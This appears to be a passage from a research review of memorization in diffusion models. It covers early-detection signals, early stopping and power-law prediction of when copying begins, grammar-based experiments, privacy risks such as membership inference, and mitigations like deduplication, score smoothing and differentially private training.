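Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, check a picture throughout its generation. Each check could raise a false alarm, so they set a single threshold using the highest score that each of several hundred original pictures reaches at any step. With a false-alarm target of 5%, they caught over 99% of copies from a CIFAR-10 model, often well before sampling ended. But they left out pictures with an SSCD similarity between 0.5 and 0.9, which are the hardest to classify.

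*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* locates the memorized part of a picture. An area can vary little because the model has memorized it or because all such pictures look alike there. To tell these cases apart, the method subtracts the curvature of a less-trained version of the same model, or of the model without a prompt. For a fine-tuned model, the base model would be a natural choice for that comparison.

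Flagging memorized prompts is a different task from finding when memorization begins. A prompt detector separates clear cases in a finished model, but at onset only a few captions produce copies, and many of those copies may be borderline. Suppose 8 of 8,192 training captions have just begun to produce copies. A detector that catches 94% of such captions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 7 or 8 correctly and 82 wrongly. It would have flagged 82 before onset, so the total would hardly change.

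The threshold is also hard to keep fixed during training. Fine-tuning teaches the model what new captions mean, which can widen the difference between its estimates with and without a prompt even if it copies nothing. Comparing training captions with held-out captions at every checkpoint could control for this, but none of these studies does so. Jing and colleagues' method also needs examples of copies to train its scoring model, and there are none before onset.

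Wen and colleagues came closest to using such a signal during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others, and skipped any example for which the difference exceeded a threshold. This reduced copying and lengthened training by about 10%, from roughly nine hours to ten. The added time is small enough to make monitoring the difference throughout a run practical, but they used it to filter examples and did not compare when it rose with when the first copies appeared.

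### Comparison of the signals

| Signal | Data needed | Cost | Timing relative to first copies | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy count | Training images | 500,000 network runs for 10,000 pictures | Detects copies directly, but can miss rare ones | Small models from scratch; fine-tuned Stable Diffusion |
| FID | Reference images | Similar to copy count | No reliable relationship | CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet models from scratch |
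| Training and held-out curvature | Training and held-out images | 32 second-derivative calculations per image | Separates as copying accelerates; peaks late | CelebA and ImageNet models from scratch |
| Stable rank | None | No network runs | Not established | 18 CIFAR-10 runs |
| Score divergence | Held-out images, plus training or generated images | 64 network runs per image | 25,000 steps earlier in one CelebA run | CelebA and CIFAR-10 models from scratch |
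| Basin volume | Same as score divergence | Repeated denoising of each image | Earlier | CelebA and CIFAR-10 models from scratch |
| Cyclic denoising | Training images, to confirm copies | Tens to hundreds of rounds per picture | Finds training images when ordinary sampling produces no copies | CelebA and CIFAR-10 models from scratch; released Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
| Free-energy criterion | None | Little beyond generating pictures | Not tested within a run | Fine-tuned CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ models |
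| Difference with and without the prompt | Prompts, including ordinary ones to set the threshold | As little as one sampling step per prompt | Not measured | Released Stable Diffusion; used as a filter in fine-tuning |

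## Early stopping: choosing the step, what it prevents and what it costs

If copying begins only after a period of useful learning, stopping training between the two should prevent copying. The best evidence for this comes from the half-billion-weight U-Net that Favero and colleagues trained from scratch on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At the step where its training and validation losses separated, the model had an FID of 5.4, and none of the 32,768 pictures it generated was a copy. The true copy rate was therefore probably below 1 in 10,000, at least for the whole-image copies that the ratio rule can detect. FID was lowest at about that step and rose afterward, so stopping there did not reduce quality by this measure.

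Early stopping had little copying to prevent in this run, though, because only 1% of the output was copies even at the end of training, compared with up to 100% for smaller training sets. Stopping matters more for small sets, but it also gives models trained on them less time to learn. The evidence for fine-tuning is the Stable Diffusion run described earlier, whose early checkpoint produced pictures about as varied as real ones.

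### Predicting the step from smaller runs

One way to choose the step is to stop when a gap appears between training and held-out loss. Another is to measure onset on small subsets and extrapolate to the full dataset. The final run can then train on every image, and the learning rate can follow a schedule that ends at the planned step. Favero and colleagues fitted a power law, τ_mem = c·nᵝ, to runs with at most 2,048 images, and it predicted onset for 16,384 images to within 12%.

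Suppose someone wants to fine-tune a model on 8,000 images and first runs three random subsets until the loss gap passes a fixed threshold (these figures are invented):

| Training images | Onset step |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 | 4,200 |

The power law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, ln τ_mem = ln c + β ln n. The best fit has β = 0.97 and predicts onset at step 15,900 for 8,000 images. Stopping at about step 14,000 allows for a 12% error. The three small runs take 7,400 steps in total, about half as many as the final run.

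The prediction is sensitive to errors in the small runs. If the first onset had been 1,000 instead of 1,100, β would be 1.04 and the predicted onset 17,800. Fixing β at 1, which most experiments support, makes the prediction steadier. It gives 17,100 with the original figures and 16,500 with the changed one. A cautious user would calculate the onset both with β fitted and with β fixed at 1, and take the earlier step.

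Small subsets also hide duplicates. If a photograph appears twice among 8,000, a random subset of 1,000 that contains one copy has about a one in eight chance of containing the other. The small runs would miss most of the early copying that duplicates cause in the full set, so it is best to remove duplicates first.

The constant c varies widely between setups, so anyone who changes the model, the optimizer or its settings needs new calibration runs.

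Batch size needs particular care because the evidence conflicts. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 runs, one could convert an onset step τ measured with n images and batch size B to a new setup with n′ images and batch size B′:

τ′ = τ · (n′/n) · (B/B′)

By this formula, if onset comes at step 4,200 with 2,000 images in batches of 16, it would also come at step 4,200 with 8,000 images in batches of 64. Favero and colleagues found no effect of batch size in small networks, so their result would put the second onset at step 16,800. Someone who relied on the wrong rule could stop at four times the onset step. Using the same batch size in the calibration runs and the final run avoids the problem.

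### When there are too few examples

Stopping early cannot make up for missing data. Favero and colleagues show this with strings from an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, where a program can check whether each new string is valid. The grammar starts with one of 16 symbols and replaces every symbol with a pair, three times in all, which gives a string of eight. At each level, every symbol has four allowed replacements. A string is valid if allowed replacements can produce it.

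The lowest level of rules governs neighboring symbols, and the highest governs the string as a whole. With v symbols and m replacements for each, a network needs about v·mˡ⁺¹ examples to learn the lowest l levels. Here v = 16 and m = 4, so it needs about 256 examples for the first level, 1,024 for the first two and 4,096 for all three, which is less than 2% of the 262,144 strings the grammar can produce.

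Favero and colleagues trained networks of about 400 million weights on sets of 256 to 16,384 strings. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, the share of invalid strings fell only when the network began to copy its training data, so its output was never both fully valid and new. With 16,384, more than 85% of the output was valid after about 4,096 steps, and copying began much later.

A network could get a high score for validity by repeating a few safe patterns, so the researchers also checked which rules it used. At step 32,768, before onset, the network trained on 16,384 strings used all the rules about equally often and combined them almost independently, as the grammar does. (Even a perfect generator would match a training string about 6% of the time here, because the training set contains a sixteenth of all valid strings.)

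A second grammar, with five levels and strings of 32 symbols, shows what an early checkpoint looks like when data are scarce. Learning all its rules takes roughly 10,000 examples, but the network had only 1,024. It learned the lowest levels one after another, and satisfied the rules of the two highest only once it was copying training examples. Stopping before onset therefore gave strings that were correct over short stretches but wrong as a whole.

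A training set must therefore be large enough to reveal the rules, and onset must come late enough for the network to learn them. A pretrained image model has already learned much about how faces or rooms are structured, so fine-tuning may need fewer examples than training from scratch. But the model still has to learn what is specific to the new collection, such as how disease appears on a scan. If there are too few images to show this, a model stopped early may produce convincing pictures that are medically wrong.

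### Some images are memorized before others

The loss gap and the overall copy rate are averages, so they can miss a few memorized images. If a model has memorized 8 of its 8,000 training images and its loss on each has fallen by 0.02, the average training loss falls by only 0.00002, far below the threshold of 0.004 in the earlier example.

A single stopping step does not suit every image, and the mismatch is clearest for duplicates. If an image appears ten times in the training set, a step suited to the whole set comes about ten times too late for that image.

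Isolated images may also be at greater risk. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study how many other training images lie near a given one. Let p be the probability that a random image from the population falls within a fixed distance of a point. With n training images, the expected number near that point is np, and the probability that there are none is

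(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

With 10,000 training images and p = 1/1,000, the expected number of neighbors is ten, and an empty neighborhood is almost impossible. With p = 1/100,000, the neighborhood is empty 90% of the time. The theory applies in very high dimensions to a model that has fitted its training data exactly. Under these conditions, the same model can produce new samples in well-covered regions and copies in poorly covered ones.

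Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 subsets of 1,000 or more images and found that the models copied isolated training images more than others. They measured isolation by an image's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbors. As the training sets grew, copying disappeared first among the less isolated images. The models copied trucks and cars more than airplanes and ships, which often share a blue background. In similar experiments on CelebA, models copied portraits with hats more than portraits without.

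Part of this pattern may come from the ratio rule, which can miss copies where training images lie close together. A generated picture at distance 3 from its original counts as a copy if the second-nearest training image is at distance 12, but as new if that image is at distance 6. Merger and Goldt ran held-out photographs through the same distance comparison and found almost no trend. This rules out some explanations, but the ratio rule could still contribute to the pattern.

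They also compared models trained on different numbers of images, not successive checkpoints of one model, so their results do not show that isolated images are copied earlier. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* followed models through training and found the opposite. Its CelebA experiment used 10,000 portraits and estimated how common each one was from 40 labeled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. The experiment generated 50,000 pictures at each checkpoint, and copies of portraits with common attributes appeared first.

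The two findings can both be true because the studies measure different things. Two portraits can share the same attributes and still be far apart in pixels. The studies also count copies differently. Suppose a model generates two pictures near an isolated portrait, one of them a copy, and 100 near a typical portrait, five of them copies. Pictures near the isolated portrait are copies more often (50% against 5%), but the typical portrait has more copies in total, so its first copy is likely to appear sooner. For early stopping, both kinds of image are worth checking directly, for example by generating many pictures from their captions.

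Partial copying can begin even earlier. In its grammar experiments, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* measures this by counting fragments of strings:

λ = (N_c − N_g f) / (N_g(1 − f))

N_g is the number of valid fragments the model generates, N_c is how many of them occur in the training set, and f is the share of all valid fragments that the training set contains. A fair generator has λ = 0. If the training set contains 30% of all valid fragments and 400 of 1,000 generated fragments occur in it, λ is (400 − 300)/(1,000 − 300), or 0.14. In the experiments, λ rose before the models copied any whole string.

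At about the same stage, the models overproduced common features. The CelebA model had a phase when its FID was good and it had barely begun to copy, but its portraits had increasingly common attributes. In the grammar runs, the held-out loss generally rose before this bias appeared, so stopping at that rise would avoid it. But the two events can be close together, so someone who saves checkpoints too far apart may miss the right one.

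### No copies does not mean private

Verma and colleagues used repeated noising and denoising to recover training images from early-stopped checkpoints that produced no copies. Outputs can also drift toward the training data before the held-out loss reaches its minimum. Stopping on a different signal doesn't remove the problem. The rule based on stable rank, for example, reduced memorization but didn't necessarily eliminate it.

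An attacker may not need to recover an image. Membership inference means working out whether a particular image was in the training set, and Verma and colleagues show that score divergence can be used to do this. If a model was trained only on scans of people with a certain cancer, knowing that someone's scan was in the set reveals their diagnosis. Searching generated images for near-copies does not test whether an attacker can infer membership.

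### Alternatives to stopping

Other methods change the data, the way training proceeds or the score that the network learns. Most can be combined with early stopping:

| Method | What it changes | Cost | Use with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Training set | Searching for near-duplicates | Do it before choosing the step |
| Large learning rate | Which minima training can settle in | Possible loss of detail, unstable training | Measure onset at the new rate |
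| Score smoothing | Training target or network input | Usually higher FID; a neighbor search for one version | Possible, but the onset may change |
| Differentially private training | Every weight update | Lower image quality | Fewer steps reduce the privacy loss |

Deduplication is the easiest measure to recommend. In Yu and colleagues' LoRA experiments, it made generated images less similar to the training images and, in most comparisons, changed quality scores only slightly. It does not replace early stopping, because models also copy images that appear only once.

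Large learning rates work by preventing training from settling at some solutions. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ = 10, a rate of 0.05 halves the distance at each step, but a rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, so training overshoots by more each time and cannot settle there. *Taking a Big Step* proves that, when the noise level σ is low enough, a learning rate above a bound proportional to σ² prevents stable convergence to a score arbitrarily close to the empirical one. The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks.

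An experiment in the same paper shows a possible drawback of a high learning rate. A small network trained on ten points in the plane generated near-copies at a learning rate of 0.05. At a rate of 2, it generated points that resembled a single Gaussian fitted to the data. This was correct because the ten points came from a Gaussian, but real images have structure that a single Gaussian would miss. Memorization also still began after fewer steps at higher rates in Marion and Wu's image models, so a higher rate does not justify training for longer.

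Score smoothing reduces the influence of the nearest training image. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) divides the exponents in the formula for the weights wᵢ by a temperature T. If two training images have weights of 0.999 and 0.001, a temperature of 10 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33, so the target at low noise becomes a blend of nearby training images. A simpler version removes the noise level from the network's inputs, which also spreads the weights.

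When Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,200 pictures of cats and caracals (wild cats with long ears), their standard model copied, while the smoothed one produced new combinations, such as a gray cat with a caracal's face and short ears. On CIFAR-10, FID rose from 6.5 to 7.3 without the noise input and to about 8 with moderate temperature smoothing. Strong smoothing over the 100 nearest images in pixel space raised it to 51, but choosing neighbors by their visual features kept it near 8. Zhou and colleagues also treat a lower ratio of test FID to training FID as a sign of better generalization. This is weak evidence, because Marion and Wu found that the two scores stay close even when a model copies.

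These models were trained from scratch. Temperature smoothing in fine-tuning would require finding neighbors for each training image, and it is unclear which images should count as neighbors when they have captions. Removing the noise input would also change a network that relied on it throughout pretraining.

Differentially private training is the only one of these methods with a formal privacy guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible trained models,

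P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When the differential privacy parameters ε and δ are small, anyone who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether it trained on a given image. DP-SGD, the standard method for training with this guarantee, limits the size of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the sum before every weight update.

The noise lowers image quality. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) attributes much of this loss in LoRA fine-tuning to adding noise to every trained parameter at every step. It proposes a network that generates the LoRA weights from a compact description of the dataset, so that noise is added only once, to that description. Across 100 fine-tuning datasets, this gave much lower FID than DP-SGD.

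Yu and colleagues compared private LoRA training with deduplication on sets that originally contained 50 images repeated 50 times each. Lower similarity and higher aesthetic scores are better:

| Training images | Model | SSCD, deduplicated | SSCD, private | Aesthetic score, deduplicated | Aesthetic score, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 5.04 | 4.85 |
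| Pokémon | SDXL | 0.63 | 0.66 | 4.74 | 4.40 |
| Celebrity portraits | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 5.47 | 5.25 |
| Celebrity portraits | SDXL | 0.56 | 0.70 | 5.05 | 4.60 |

Private training gave worse aesthetic scores in all four cases and higher similarity in three. The repeated images probably explain much of this. The privacy guarantee covers one training example at a time, and ε is 50 times as large for 50 identical copies, so private training also needs deduplication.

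Stopping early also helps private training because every step uses up some of the privacy budget. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that a pretrained model needs fewer private steps than one trained from scratch, so it loses less privacy and can produce better images at the same ε. But the choice of stopping step can itself leak information if it depends on the private images. One would have to fix the step in advance, perhaps from runs on similar public data, or count the choice toward the privacy budget.

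### Does early stopping explain why large models rarely copy?

Developers of large models usually stop training because of cost, not because they have detected memorization. Marion and Wu argue that this practice, together with the linear growth of onset time, largely explains why large diffusion models do not memorize, and that researchers should focus on what models learn before onset. They acknowledge that their experiments used CIFAR-10 and that some of the results may not carry over to larger models.

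Suppose a model makes three passes over two billion images in batches of 2,048. This takes about 3 million steps, or 0.0015 steps per image. The small CelebA models needed about 300 steps per image before they copied, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion showed no obvious copying after one step per image. Even large errors in these figures would not bring a typical image close to memorization onset.

Yet Stable Diffusion and Imagen did copy some of their training images. Repetition in the training data partly explains these exceptions, but may not be enough if the number of steps determines onset. An image that occurs 34 times, the average for the closest matches in the Somepalli study, carries the same weight in training as an image that occurs once in a set of about 59 million. At one step per image, onset would still take about 59 million steps.

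Counting exposures gives a different answer, because in three passes the model would see an image with 34 copies about 100 times. Copying in Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on LAION-10k seems to have become common between 16 and 160 passes, so 100 exposures could be enough. This fits Marion and Wu's finding that onset depends on passes when batches are small, though the comparison is crude because pretraining and fine-tuning differ in learning rate and batch size. Distinctive captions could also have made the copied images easier to memorize.

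Limited capacity is another possible explanation for why large models rarely copy. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has fewer than a billion weights, so it might be unable to memorize two billion images however long it trained. Because developers stop training long before onset, we cannot tell from the finished model whether longer training would have led to copying or limited capacity would have prevented it. Marion and Wu's account explains well why typical images are not copied, but it does not establish that training time is the only reason or predict which images a large model will copy.

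It offers little reassurance for fine-tuning, because a set of 8,000 images is 250,000 times smaller than a set of two billion, and an ordinary training run is long enough to reach the onset of memorization.
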